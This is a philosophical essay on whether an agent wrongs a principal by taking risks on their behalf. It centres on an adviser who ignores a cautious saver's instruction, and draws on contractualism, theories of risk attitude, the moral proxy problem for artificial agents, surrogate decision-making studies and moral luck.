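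Contractualist philosophers ask whether we can justify an act to each person it affects. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* describes two main views they hold about risky acts. Those who judge complaints after the event will side with the losers, since a client who lost $500,000 has a much bigger complaint than any winner could have made about missing out on $100,000. Those who judge by people's prospects beforehand may approve of the bets, because every client stood to gain on average. But they shouldn't approve if they count the clients' own attitudes to risk, because judged by those attitudes, the bets made every client's prospects worse.

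The article proposes judging complaints by the objective risk beforehand rather than by what people knew. This could matter to an investor who lost money in a company that had secretly collapsed the day before they invested. The adviser may have thought the chance of loss was 10 percent, but the objective chance was already much higher.

The 900 winners lost nothing, but the average result doesn't justify overriding them either. If they had refused the bet, the adviser overrode each of them just as much as the losers, before anyone could tell who would win. The other clients' gains are no reason for having ignored a winner's refusal.

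### Better results that everyone would refuse

When an agent chooses for many people, a better result for the group can conflict with what every member wants. This is a difficulty for the thought that the $40 million must matter because it is what they get altogether. Mogensen (2022), an earlier version of Mogensen's paper, gives a simple example. Afryea and Beom-seok can each have a welfare of 5 for certain, or someone can flip a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. The flip is sure to raise their total from 10 to 11. But if both have r(p) = p², the flip is worth only 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 to each of them, so both would prefer the certain 5.

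This conflict remains even if we care about equality and don't just add up welfare. Many people would prefer two people at 5 to one at 11 and one at nothing, although the second total is higher. In Mogensen's other example, someone draws one of 100 tickets. Afryea and Beom-seok both have the preferences Allais described, preferring the certain $1 million in one choice and the larger but less likely prize in the other.

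| Ticket | Plan E | Plan F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 89 | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing |
| 90 to 99 | Afryea $5 million, Beom-seok $1 million | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $5 million |
| 100 | Afryea nothing, Beom-seok $1 million | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing |

Plan F gives Afryea $1 million for certain and gives Beom-seok the 10 percent chance of $5 million, so both prefer it. But whichever ticket comes up, the two plans pay out the same amounts and differ at most in who gets which amount. Someone who cares impartially about results therefore has no reason to prefer plan F. If plan E paid each of them an extra dollar, it would have the better result whichever ticket came up, and both would presumably still want plan F.

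Simon Blessenohl drew attention to this kind of conflict in 2020. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) describes his dilemma as sometimes having to choose between an option that everyone likes less than an alternative and one that is sure to turn out worse than an alternative. Blessenohl's argument involved people with different attitudes to risk, but *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (Nebel 2020) showed that the conflict can arise even when everyone has the same attitude. Grouping clients by their attitude to risk therefore doesn't help.

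Nebel also shows that an agent can go wrong by being cautious on behalf of the group. Two people, Cat and Dan, face two equally likely situations. Under the first policy, Cat and Dan each get 32 in the first situation, and they get 56 and 24 respectively in the second. Under the second policy, they get 32 and 28 in the first situation, and 60 and 32 in the second. The second policy improves both people's prospects, and each would choose it however cautious they were. But a planner who gives extra weight to whoever is worse off, and is cautious about how well the group does, may choose the first policy because its results vary less in value, even though neither Cat nor Dan faces the risk the planner is avoiding.

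Mogensen responds that respect for people's attitudes favors plan F, and concludes that anyone who chooses it must care about something other than how good the results are. Cibinel keeps the focus on results but denies that welfare is all that makes them good. In his example, one medicine will completely cure one of two patients, with equal chances for each, while another will partly cure both. He thinks it is better for one to be cured and the other ill if both patients like risk, and better for both to partly recover if both are cautious. But he also proves that views like his must either neglect welfare in some important way or favor some people because of their attitudes to risk even when nothing is uncertain. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* instead tries to escape the dilemma by looking at the complaints that individuals could make.

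Looking only at individual prospects can also mislead. In an example from *Assessing risky social situations*, a change in the climate will either help people at high latitudes and hurt those near the equator, or do the reverse. Nobody's expected welfare falls, because everyone might gain or lose. But welfare is sure to be much worse distributed than before, so it would be absurd to call the change harmless.

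A government has to face this conflict because it answers to everybody at once. The adviser's position is easier, because each of the 1,000 clients hired the adviser to look after that client's own money. None of them asked for the highest total across all clients, so the adviser has no mandate to sacrifice what each client wanted in order to increase it.

### Whose caution should a machine have?

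Software makes the adviser's position less clear, because the people who design it choose for all its users at once. An artificial agent, such as a self-driving car or a trading program, may stand in for its individual user, or for the designers and regulators who control many such agents. Thoma calls the question of whom it stands in for the *moral proxy problem*, and argues that how the agent should treat risk depends on the answer.

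In one of Thoma's cases, a rescue center can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50 percent chance of saving three and otherwise saves nobody. She thinks many people would choose to save the one for certain, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. But suppose a designer has to settle 100 such choices at once. The safe policy saves 100 people, while the risky one saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5 percent chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma thinks the safe policy is unreasonably cautious from the designer's position.

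She finds the same pattern with a car that must either stay in its lane, with a 0.3 percent chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1 percent chance of killing two. A driver who faces this choice once might reasonably stay in lane to rule out two deaths. But a regulator could hardly defend staying in lane as a policy, because over 100,000 such choices it kills 300 people on average, while changing lanes kills 200.

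By this reasoning, the designers of an investment program might make the saver's bet for all 1,000 clients. However, the savings case differs importantly from Thoma's examples. In the rescue case, each person either lives or dies, so someone equally likely to be any of the four victims would prefer the risky policy's 37.5 percent chance of rescue to the safe policy's 25 percent, however cautious they were. The designer overrides only the rescuers' caution. In the savings case, the clients bear the risk themselves, and they could end up with $100,000, $600,000 or $700,000. A cautious client can reasonably give up a good chance of $700,000 to avoid ending up with $100,000, so every client would still refuse the policy that is better on average.

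Designers sometimes have a better reason to set one rule for everybody. If self-driving cars coordinate their speeds, they may prevent traffic jams, and each user can see how this benefits them. Thoma stresses that her cases differ. When outcomes are independent, imposing a neutral attitude to risk doesn't improve any user's options, and only makes the program choose differently than a cautious user would.

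Thoma acknowledges that both answers have drawbacks. If artificial agents follow their users' caution, the total results will almost certainly be worse. If they follow the designers' view, companies and governments will control choices that individuals used to make, in matters where reasonable people disagree. Sharing responsibility between users and designers is also awkward, because it seems unfair to blame designers for extra deaths that result from respecting users' caution, or to blame users for gambles they would never have approved. She adds that artificial agents are normally designed to maximize the average value of whatever goal the designers specify, which makes them neutral about risk. This standard approach therefore tacitly builds in the designers' view, though few people seem to have noticed.

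For a program that manages one person's retirement, the user's side has the stronger argument. The designers can see the whole $40 million, but they don't share it among the users, and they can let each user choose a level of risk.

### Gold from the sky

The adviser's only remaining defense is that $100,000 is a large enough benefit to excuse the method. Seana Shiffrin's example of the falling gold makes this doubtful. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout *Seana Shiffrin, 'Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm'* gives a version in which a man called Wealthy can give away his money only by dropping gold bricks from a hot-air balloon. One brick breaks the arm of an islander called Unlucky, who keeps the gold and is richer overall. Shiffrin thinks Unlucky can still demand compensation for the arm.

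A drowning person whose arm is broken by their rescuer also ends up injured but better off overall, yet they have no such claim. Shiffrin explains the difference by the purpose of the injury. It is generally permissible to cause someone a lesser harm to prevent a greater one, but not to give them a *pure benefit*, a benefit that doesn't consist in preventing or removing a harm. For example, you may burn someone's arm without asking to keep fire from their face, but it is much less clear that you may do so to make their face extremely attractive.

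The saver's extra $100,000 looks like a pure benefit, because they were already heading for a comfortable retirement and the adviser risked it to make them richer. Hecht's bet for the client in a coma might count as preventing a harm, because the client will be poor without it. Extra money can also prevent a harm when it pays for care that someone would otherwise go without, but nothing in the saver's case suggests that $600,000 would have left them without such care.

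Critics can explain the two verdicts without Shiffrin's distinction. The drowning person would presumably have agreed to the rescue, while Unlucky might have refused the gold on those terms. Shiffrin replies that the difference between preventing harm and giving benefits remains even when people are equally likely to agree. She also suggests that agreement is harder to predict for benefits, because people differ more about what these are worth to them. That is plausible for money, since nearly everyone wants to avoid drowning, but people with $600,000 differ a good deal in what they would risk for another $100,000.

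Another objection in the handout is that Wealthy might have killed someone. Dropping gold on people would be wrong even if it all landed in the grass, so the danger may partly explain why Wealthy's act seems wrong. This makes Shiffrin's example weaker evidence about harms and benefits, but more useful for thinking about the saver, who was exposed to danger but not injured. Shiffrin also appeals to a principle against imposing significant burdens *and risks* on people without their consent.

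That principle has a consequence that many people reject. Shiffrin accepts that by having children, all parents impose serious burdens and risks on them without their consent, and can therefore be liable for the resulting harms. A critic may be more certain that ordinary parents owe no such compensation than that Unlucky is entitled to any. An adviser can't easily use this reply, because the adviser could have phoned the saver to ask, while parents can't ask a child before conceiving it.

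## Whether caution is valued for itself or only as a means

Views about the saver's bet differ first on why the saver is cautious. A saver might dislike bets only because they can lose money, in which case the winning bet gave them more of what they wanted. But they might also want their retirement not to depend on a gamble, and then the adviser took away something they wanted, even though they ended up richer.

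Thoma raises the issue in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* with the two medical treatments, one certain to shorten the patient's life by 2 years and the other with a 10 percent chance of shortening it by 18. Suppose the patient is as cautious as the saver, with r(p) = p². For him, the second treatment is as bad as a certain loss of about 3.4 years, so he would choose the first. But he is unconscious, and his daughter picks the second treatment for him. He is lucky and loses no time.

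According to Thoma, whether the father missed out on something he wanted depends on what kind of attitude his caution is. If it is only a way of pursuing his ends, he got everything he wanted, though he would have gone about it differently. If he also cares about the chances themselves, his daughter deprived him of something he valued, even though she saved him two years.

### Caution as a way of pursuing ends

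Buchak treats caution as a way of pursuing ends. In her theory, a person's utilities cover everything they want for its own sake, and the risk function r represents neither a belief nor a desire. Stefánsson and Bradley (2019) quote her in *What Is Risk Aversion?* as saying that r measures "how an agent structures the potential realizations of some of his aims."

A lot of ordinary caution seems to be valued only as a means. Suppose a woman going to a wedding always takes the earlier train in case of delays, though she doesn't enjoy waiting when she arrives. If somebody else books her ticket, picks the later train, and it runs on time, she gets to the wedding and has an extra hour in bed. She may be annoyed with whoever booked it, but it is hard to name anything she wanted and didn't get.

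On this account, the daughter and the adviser each used a means that the principal would not have used, and it worked. This supports the simple view, on which the saver has no complaint, but doesn't prove it. People can be wronged without missing out on anything they wanted, as the owner of the bed seems to be in Ripstein's nap example.

### Caution as a desire about chances

Stefánsson and Bradley think Buchak has misdescribed cautious people. They imagine a man who values each dollar equally but prefers $5 for certain to a gamble worth $5 on average. Buchak accepts the usual description of desires as attitudes that we try to make the world fit. This man tries to make the world fit his caution by turning down bets and hedging the risks he already has. So his caution looks like a desire that chances be spread in one way and not another.

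If Stefánsson and Bradley are right, people can be cautious about one good and not about another. They mention a professional gambler who judges casino bets by their average payoff but is extremely unwilling to take risks with his health. A daughter who had watched her father play poker for years might know very little about which medical treatment he would want.

I doubt the argument about fitting the world settles much, because people also arrange the world to suit what they want merely as a means. Someone can carry an umbrella every day only to stay dry. An earlier paper has a better argument, which is easiest to follow with the saver's numbers.

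Suppose the saver values the bet by averaging its possible outcomes, weighted by the known odds. Suppose also that once they know how it turned out, they no longer care what the chances were. Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, call this second assumption *Chance Neutrality*. Under both assumptions, the bet is worth its average of 640, and the saver should choose it over the safe plan's 600. The saver refuses, so at least one of the assumptions must be false of them. Buchak rejects the averaging. Stefánsson and Bradley keep the averaging and reject Chance Neutrality, so on their view a cautious person can mind having faced a chance of disaster even after the disaster has failed to happen.

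The two accounts disagree mainly about whether the saver values caution for itself or only as a means. The saver's refusal to bet doesn't settle this, because both accounts predict it. An adviser could watch the saver turn down bets for thirty years and still not know whether placing a winning bet for them would deprive them of anything.

Stefánsson and Bradley describe a driver who gets home and finds that one wheel was so loose that only luck kept it from coming off on the motorway. The standard view in economics and decision theory is that the risk was not bad for the driver, given that there was no accident. Stefánsson and Bradley reject this view as a general rule, and give two examples of people who care about chances for their own sake.

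The first is a mountaineer who doesn't want to die but would find climbing worthless without some danger. The second is a man whose father plans to give a spare watch to the man's sibling. The man doesn't particularly want the watch, but he is outraged that he had no chance of getting it, and is satisfied once his father agrees to toss a coin. He would much rather lose the toss than have no chance at all.

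One could reply that the mountaineer really wants excitement or admiration, and that danger is only a means to these. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that she wouldn't value a simulated climb nearly as much even if it were equally exciting, and that she wants admiration only if she has earned it by facing real risks. The reply is even weaker for the man and the watch, because having a chance is part of being treated fairly.

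These examples persuade me that people can sensibly care about chances that came to nothing, but they don't show that most savers do. The mountaineer and the man with the watch can each explain what the danger meant to them. A saver whose religion forbids gambling could do the same, and would have lost something even if the investment paid off. But many cautious people, if asked what is bad about a risky investment, would say only that they might lose their money. They seem to value caution as a means, much as Bowen's skier wants snow only in order to ski.

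### What a winning bet can take away

Even a saver who does care about chances may have lost nothing if the bet won. Weirich also thinks people can dislike risk for itself. In *Evaluation of an Act*, he calculates an act's value as its expected utility, leaving its risk aside, plus the value of the risk itself, which is negative for a cautious person. If the saver dislikes this bet's risk as much as they would dislike losing $54,000, the bet is worth 640 − 54 = 586, the same as under Buchak's formula with r(p) = p².

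Goldschmidt and Nissan-Rozen divide the second part of the sum further in *The intrinsic value of risky prospects*. They distinguish how much a person likes or dislikes a gamble's chances overall from how much they like or dislike them *given* each result. The overall figure is the average of the others, weighted by their probabilities. For the saver,

−54 = 0.9 × (dislike if the bet wins) + 0.1 × (dislike if the bet loses).

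Many pairs of numbers satisfy this. One saver might mind the gamble equally whether it wins or loses, at −54 in either case. Another might mind it only if it loses, at −540, because losing your savings in a bet is more bitter than losing them in a bank failure. A third might mind it only if it wins, at −60, and think of the winnings as tainted. All three value the bet at 586 and refuse it.

After the gamble wins, the second saver has $700,000 and no regrets. The other two have something to regret, worth $54,000 to one and $60,000 to the other. But they are also $100,000 richer than they would have been, so they are better off overall even by their own standards. A saver would be worse off only if they minded the winning gamble by more than $100,000. Someone with a religious objection to gambling might mind it that much, but such people are probably uncommon among financial advisers' clients.

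So the two accounts of caution differ less than they seem to. If someone cares about chances in themselves, a winning bet can still deprive them of something, but it doesn't have to, and it rarely harms them overall in the usual sense. Anyone who bases the saver's complaint on the saver's love of safety will mostly have to say that the adviser harmed the saver in one respect but benefited them more in another.

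### Caution as a resolution

In *Risk and motivation* (2019), Murray and Buchak hold that an attitude to risk is best understood as an intention, rather than a desire or just a habit. The intention is a standing policy about how much weight to give the possibility of a good result against the possibility of a bad one. Some philosophers think that beliefs and desires settle what a person will do, and others that beliefs and judgments about values or reasons do. Murray and Buchak think that these often leave the matter open, because a person can know what they value and what reasons they have and still need to decide how much risk to accept for a better result. On their view, most everyday decisions depend on having such a policy.

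If that is right, the saver's caution resembles a resolution, which people can break without suffering for it. Someone who resolves not to read work email on Sundays, then opens a message that turns out to be good news, has still broken the resolution.

The saver, though, didn't break a resolution. Thoma doubts that the pressure to keep one's own resolutions extends to people acting on one's behalf. The philosopher Michael Bratman, for example, traces that pressure to the goal of governing oneself, and the daughter isn't governing herself when she chooses her father's treatment.

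I think it depends on what the saver has resolved. An adviser can't break the resolution "I won't gamble" for the saver, because it is about the saver's own conduct. But "My retirement won't depend on a gamble" is about the money, whoever is looking after it, and the bet made it false for several months. A saver who had made the second resolution could complain that the adviser undid a decision, without claiming to dislike risk for its own sake. The complaint appeals to something close to the interest in determining one's own future, which Feinberg thought a broken promise could set back.

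### The left-hand lettuce

Suppose the saver has made no such resolution, and their caution is only their way of pursuing money. Thoma tests whether an agent must still respect it by imagining a shopper who, out of habit, always takes the left of two heads of lettuce that look equally good. If a friend does the shopping and takes the one on the right, nobody would call this disrespectful. The shopper also has no good reason to stick to the habit. If caution were a habit like this, an agent could ignore it.

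Makins gives similar examples from medicine. Some people decide quickly and others agonize, and some list pros and cons while others go with their gut. We don't expect a doctor to agonize on behalf of a patient who would have agonized.

But the shopper considers the lettuces equally good, so the habit only breaks a tie, while the saver's caution makes one option better than the other by the saver's own standards, 600 against 586. The friend in the supermarket also can't do any harm, since either lettuce will make the same salad, but the adviser could have left the saver with $100,000. A doctor can skip the patient's agonizing and still choose the treatment the patient would have picked, whereas a doctor who ignores the patient's caution may choose a different one.

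The example refutes the claim that agents must copy *everything* about how their principals choose, but it may still be true that they should copy whatever affects which option the principal would accept. Thoma doubts this more than I do, but allows that caution could be a mere means and still matter morally, for instance because it is part of a person's character and important to who they are. That would explain why ignoring it seems ruder than taking the wrong lettuce. This explanation would apply to some savers more than others, since many people have never thought of their caution as part of who they are.

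### Wanting a bolder agent

People also have views about their own caution. Makins describes two patients. The first always makes cautious choices about health and dislikes this, because it means never taking the risks that some benefits require. The second habitually takes risks but regards this as foolhardy. Makins thinks it would be deeply mistaken for a doctor to defer to the attitudes these patients happen to have, so he revises his view to say that doctors should defer to the attitude to risk that a patient endorses on reflection.

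He supports the revision with the same two considerations that led him to deference. First, several philosophers, including Gerald Dworkin, understand autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and accept them or try to change them, rather than just acting on the strongest one. Second, if a good life consists in getting what we want, it is hard to explain why a cigarette is bad for a smoker who craves one but is trying to quit. A common answer is that what counts is what people want to want.

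Makins adds that the revision works even if Buchak is right that caution isn't a desire, because people can have desires about caution. A patient who values caution only as a means may still want others to make decisions for them cautiously, and the daughter's gamble frustrates that desire whether or not it turns out well. But the same question applies to this desire. Does the patient want cautious decisions for their own sake, or because they tend to prevent disasters? If it is the second, the patient still gets what they wanted caution for when no disaster occurs.

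The revision could also help the adviser. Suppose the saver had often said, "I wish I weren't such a coward about money." The effect depends on how much bolder they wish they were. With r(p) = p^1.8, which is a little bolder than the saver, the bet scores about 596, still below the safe plan. With r(p) = p^1.5, it scores about 612, which is above the safe plan. The adviser would need to learn much more from the saver to know which of these they had in mind.

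A person can wish to be different without wanting someone else to act as though they already were. Many people who wish they exercised more would be furious if a friend signed them up for a marathon. The saver might want to become bolder gradually, starting with something smaller than their retirement savings.

Thoma notes that a cautious person might also like, or at least tolerate, a more daring agent. They may think caution suits their daily life but that a professional with steadier nerves should handle their investments. Makins's test is based on the attitude toward risk that people want to have themselves, so it implies that the adviser should be cautious with this client. That seems wrong. An agent should follow the attitude the principal wants the *agent* to use, which financial questionnaires could miss if they measure only how clients feel about risk.

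### How people choose for others

If people generally thought that an agent should use the principal's attitude to risk, we might expect them to do so when choosing for others. Psychologists have run many experiments on this, most comparing the risks people take for themselves with those they take for somebody else.

The results conflict. Pavel Atanasov combined 28 results from 18 studies with 4,784 participants. According to his abstract, reproduced in *We are more risk-averse for other people* on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, people were slightly more cautious for others than for themselves, by 0.15 standard deviations. The difference was 0.33 when the choice could lead to losses and was not significant when people could only gain. Atanasov suggests that people who choose for others care more about avoiding blame for a loss than about getting credit for a gain. The adviser was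 unusual by this evidence, since the saver's bet could easily have lost.

Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, analyzed a larger set of 78 results from 49 studies, with 7,576 participants, and found no overall difference between the risks people took for themselves and for others. Whether a difference appeared depended on the kind of decision and how the experimenters framed it.

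*Risky Choices on Behalf of Others* (Demnitz, 2020) lists eight results from experiments in which participants could win or lose money. People were less cautious for others than for themselves in three, more cautious in two, and equally cautious in three. Demnitz then ran two experiments in which participants used weather forecasts to choose crops or to decide whether to salt icy roads, either for themselves or for another participant. Half of them had to justify their decisions. In the road experiment, this requirement made people less cautious on behalf of strangers, which is not what one would expect if fear of blame made them careful.

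Averages like these are weak evidence about whether people defer, even when the averages agree. Suppose a bold person and a cautious person choose for each other. If each defers to the other, one choice will be bold and one cautious. The same is true if each ignores the other and chooses as they would for themselves. A study that finds no average difference between choices for oneself and choices for others is therefore compatible with both perfect deference and none.

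To tell these apart, experimenters have to ask people what they think the other person wants. *Do we make decisions for other people based on our predictions* (2019) reports three experiments that did this. In the first, 36 participants chose between 27 pairs of bets. Each pair had one bet that was likely to win a modest amount and one that was unlikely to win but paid much more, and the two were worth nearly the same on average. Participants attended two sessions, three to seven days apart. In one, they chose for themselves and gave the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In the other, they chose for another participant and guessed that person's lowest prices. The experimenters paid out on some of the choices.

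Participants picked the likelier win 76 percent of the time, both for themselves and for others. When choosing for themselves, those who valued the long shot more highly tended to pick the likelier win less often, with a correlation of −0.66. Their choices for others had almost no relation to the prices they had guessed, with a correlation of 0.08. With only 36 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate relationship, and across all three experiments predictions did help to explain choices. People who took high risks for themselves also seemed unwilling to do so for others, even when they believed the others had similar preferences.

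The same article describes an earlier study of general practitioners by Garcia-Retamero and Galesic (2012). The doctors predicted that their patients would accept at least as much risk as they themselves would, but then made more cautious choices for the patients than for themselves. Their choices did not correlate with their predictions. In another study, people made cautious vaccination decisions for a younger sister whatever the sister preferred.

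People often don't defer to what another person wants, even when they think they know what it is, which fits what Polman and Wu found in *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020). But some of the choosers' reasons may have little to do with what they owe that person, as when a doctor is cautious for fear of a lawsuit. These experiments also don't show whether people value caution for itself or only as a means, because a chooser could ignore another person's caution in either case.

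### Guessing what a patient wants

Hospitals and courts usually ask relatives who decide for unconscious patients to choose as the patient would have chosen, as well as in the patient's best interests. *Do we make decisions for other people based on our predictions* cites a systematic review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in which such surrogates correctly predicted patients' preferences in hypothetical scenarios 68 percent of the time. If the choice is whether to accept or refuse a treatment, random guessing would be right half the time.

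This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to defer to others by guessing what they would choose. But it doesn't show how well relatives understand a patient's attitude to risk in particular. A wife who wrongly predicts that her husband would refuse an operation may know exactly how cautious he is but have misjudged how much he minds being in a wheelchair. Her mistake also doesn't show that she was wrong to try to choose as he would.

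Apart from the problem of accuracy, surrogates in interviews describe being torn between the patient's values and other concerns, such as keeping the patient alive or protecting the family. The instruction to follow the patient's wishes comes from the institution, and some patients may not want their relatives to follow it strictly. A father might prefer that his daughter make a treatment choice she can live with, even if he would have chosen differently.

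An adviser could test whether a saver values caution for its own sake by offering an imaginary choice between $700,000 from a bet that might have ruined them and $680,000 from an investment that never put them at risk. A saver who picks the $680,000 objects to the gamble even when it wins, and would give up at least $20,000 to have avoided it. One who picks the $700,000 probably cares mainly about the money, but might still want the adviser to turn down every such bet, because the adviser has to choose before anyone knows which bets will win.

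## Whether a wrong depends on how things turn out

Advisers choose bets before anyone knows which will win, but clients usually judge their advisers afterward. Suppose two advisers, Wendy and Larry, each have a client exactly like the saver, who has $500,000 and has firmly told the adviser never to make bets of this kind. On the same morning, each adviser puts the client's savings into a separate bet with the usual odds. Wendy's bet wins, leaving her client with $700,000, while Larry's loses, leaving his client with $100,000.

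Larry's client is worse off, but it is less clear whether Larry wronged his client more than Wendy wronged hers, because both advisers knew the same things, ignored the same instruction and took the same risk. If a wrong depends on how things turn out, Wendy may have wronged nobody; otherwise, apart from the money, her client has the same complaint as Larry's.

### Jackson's doctor

We could judge Wendy and Larry by everything that happened, or only by what they had reason to believe that morning. An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense if it is wrong given all the facts, including ones nobody could have known. It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense if it is wrong given what the evidence supported when the agent acted.

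The philosopher Frank Jackson published the standard example in 1991. A doctor is treating a patient for a skin complaint that is unpleasant but not dangerous. One drug will relieve the complaint without completely curing it. The doctor also has two other drugs. One will cure the complaint completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which.

Almost everyone thinks the doctor should prescribe the partial cure. But the doctor knows that the best choice, given all the facts, is whichever drug would cure the patient completely. So if people ought to do what is best given all the facts, a doctor who prescribes the partial cure is knowingly doing the wrong thing. This is the main objection to the fact-relative standard. Conscientious people often can't follow it, and in a case like this they shouldn't try. If the doctor instead picks one of the other two drugs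 at random and it works, defenders of the standard have to say that the doctor did the right thing, though they can add that the doctor deserves blame for acting recklessly.

The fact-relative standard fits the way people look for advice. If a laboratory could identify the drugs, the doctor would call to find out which one to prescribe. It seems odd to say that the partial cure was the right choice until the phone call, and that the call then made another drug right. Defenders of the evidence-relative standard can accept this consequence, because what people should do often changes when they learn something. Before the call, the doctor still had to decide without the information.

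The doctor's gamble, risking death for clearer skin, is terrible for anyone, whereas the advisers' bet was better on average than the safe plan. Under the evidence-relative standard, the bet is therefore wrong only if we also consider the clients' caution or their instructions. Wendy isn't automatically in the clear under the fact-relative standard either, because one of the facts is that her client had told her not to do this, so whether she did wrong depends on what duty she had.

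| The adviser's duty | Judged by the facts | Judged by the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the client's instruction | Wendy and Larry both breached it | Wendy and Larry both breached it |
| Choose by the client's attitude to risk | Wendy and Larry both breached it | Wendy and Larry both breached it |
| Leave the client no poorer than the safe plan would | Only Larry breached it | Same verdict on both, depending on whether a 10 percent chance of loss was too high |

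Wendy's luck helps her only if her duty was about results and we judge her by the facts. Someone who believes her duty was to follow instructions can accept the fact-relative standard and still think she wronged her client.

### When the evidence is misleading

The choice of standard matters more when an agent has misleading evidence. For example, the adviser might make the bet in good faith because a colleague has filed a bolder client's questionnaire under the saver's name. On an evidence-relative view of rights, the saver had no right against the bet, because the evidence suggested that they would welcome it. Michael Zimmerman defends such a view, and Jonathan Quong defends a partly similar one. These views seem fair to the adviser, who could hardly have honored a right when all the evidence was against it.

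Bowen objects that on evidence-relative views, people's rights change whenever others get new evidence. If someone notices the filing error on Wednesday, these views imply that the saver acquired a new right that day, but it is natural to say that the adviser has found out what the saver was entitled to all along. Bowen also objects that on these views, people have no right against harmful behavior if the evidence didn't suggest that it would harm them, which Bowen thinks is very implausible in many cases. If the bet lost, the saver would be $500,000 poorer than under the safe plan, yet on these views the adviser would have infringed none of the saver's rights.

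Defenders can reduce the problem by also counting evidence the adviser could easily have obtained. A phone call would have revealed the mistake, so perhaps the saver had the right after all. But if the saver was at sea and nobody could reach them, both objections apply again.

These objections don't help Wendy, who knew exactly what her client wanted. Bowen's own Safety Condition, which takes account of what could easily have happened, also gives her the same verdict as Larry, since her bet could easily have lost. He supports the condition by arguing that people who could easily have harmed someone have taken less care than people who could not easily have done so, even if no harm results.

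If Wendy had known that her bet would win, her client might have had no complaint about risk, but Wendy would still have disobeyed an instruction.

### Kumar on how people treat one another

The philosopher Rahul Kumar's account of wronging also supports treating the two advisers alike. Kumar, a contractualist like Scanlon, holds that the principles nobody could reasonably reject determine what people may legitimately expect of one another when they decide how to act. On his view, you wrong someone when you fail to regulate your conduct toward them as those principles require. This failure often leads to harm, but the harm isn't what makes it a wrong.

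If so, Wendy wronged her client that morning, before anyone knew the result. Her client could legitimately expect her to treat the instruction as settling the matter, but she treated it as something she could ignore if the odds were good enough. Larry did the same. His client suffered a large loss, but Kumar can describe this as the same wrong with worse consequences.

Kumar's view is attractive because clients do care how their advisers make decisions, not only how much money they end up with. Its implications are less clear when bad conduct has no effect on the client's money. Suppose a third adviser decides to ignore the instruction and enters the order, but the dealer's system rejects it and the money stays in the safe plan. This adviser regulated their conduct as badly as Wendy did. Some people will agree that the adviser has already wronged the client, while others will say that the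 adviser only tried to, because the money never left the safe plan. Even if the second group is right, their objection doesn't help Wendy, since she did make the bet.

### Moral luck

Many people will still feel that Larry did something worse. Kneer and Machery's *No luck for moral luck* describes a similar pair of drivers. Sally drives home after drinking too much and kills a child who stumbles in front of her car. John has drunk just as much but drives home without incident. Philosophers have generally assumed that people judge Sally more harshly. But it is also widely accepted that people are morally responsible only for what they can control, and neither driver controlled whether a child would be in the road.

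This conflict is the problem of *moral luck*, which Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams raised in a pair of papers in 1976. Nagel thought we couldn't solve it by ignoring results and judging only people's choices, because luck also affects people's characters and the situations they face. John might never have driven drunk if he had lived within walking distance of the bar. If we ignore everything that people don't control, there may be almost nothing left to judge.

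Williams's best-known example is a painter loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art in Tahiti. Williams thought that only success could justify this choice, but he didn't think that just any piece of luck would do. Salow notes that Williams distinguished *intrinsic* failures from *extrinsic* ones. Gauguin's project turns out to be a mistake if he has no talent, but not if he is brilliant and falls too ill to paint. Williams's view may not help Wendy, because the result of her bet looks more like the illness. It doesn't show whether gambling with her client's savings was worthwhile.

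Williams also allowed that Gauguin's family could reproach him, however well he painted. Success would give him a defense, but they wouldn't have to accept it. The same seems true of Wendy. She can be glad she made the bet, but her client doesn't have to accept that as an answer to the complaint.

### Three replies

Zimmerman argues that luck affects what people are responsible *for*, but not how blameworthy they are. Larry and Wendy are both responsible for a forbidden bet, but Larry is also responsible for a loss of $500,000 and Wendy for a gain. Larry is responsible for more harm, but this doesn't make him a worse adviser or show that he chose worse than Wendy.

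A different reply is that luck changes only what people owe afterward. Suppose two people each borrow a neighbor's ladder without asking, and one of the ladders breaks. Both should have asked, but only one has to buy a replacement. We treat them differently because one neighbor needs a ladder, and we can do so without thinking that one borrower behaved worse.

Some philosophers instead hold that the wrong itself depends partly on the results. Hurd and Moore, for example, hold that people who take unreasonable risks are culpable but violate nobody's rights unless they cause harm. On this view, Larry wronged his client, and Wendy avoided wronging hers only by luck. A more moderate view is that both advisers wronged their clients by disobeying them, and Larry also wronged his by losing the money.

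The objection to letting results matter is that Larry had no more control over the result than Wendy did. This is a strong objection to blaming him more, but a weaker one to saying that his client has a greater complaint, because people's complaints are partly about what happened to them. On the moderate version, Larry can have committed a further wrong without having been more at fault. That is a reasonable way to describe the clients' complaints, but it means that Wendy's client still has a complaint too.

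### What Wendy and Larry owe

On all these replies, Larry owes compensation and Wendy does not. Larry has to pay his client $500,000 to make the client as well off as the safe plan would have, while Wendy's client has lost nothing.

The replies differ more about apologies. If luck affects only what people are responsible for, or only what they owe afterward, Wendy should apologize for making the bet just as Larry should. Larry must also address the loss, though this needn't mean he was more at fault. Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and feels a need to make amends that no bystander would feel. On Hurd and Moore's view, Wendy has no wrong to apologize to her client for, though she could still admit that she had been reckless. On the moderate version, both advisers must apologize, and Larry has two things to apologize for.

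A firm deciding whether to dismiss Larry and Wendy should mostly consider what they are likely to do next. Both have shown that they will ignore a client's instruction when they like the odds. Dismissing Larry and promoting Wendy would be a mistake on any of these views, because even those who think that only Larry wronged his client agree that Wendy was just as reckless. If the loss had frightened other clients, the firm might have a reason to treat Larry more harshly, but that reason would be to protect its reputation.

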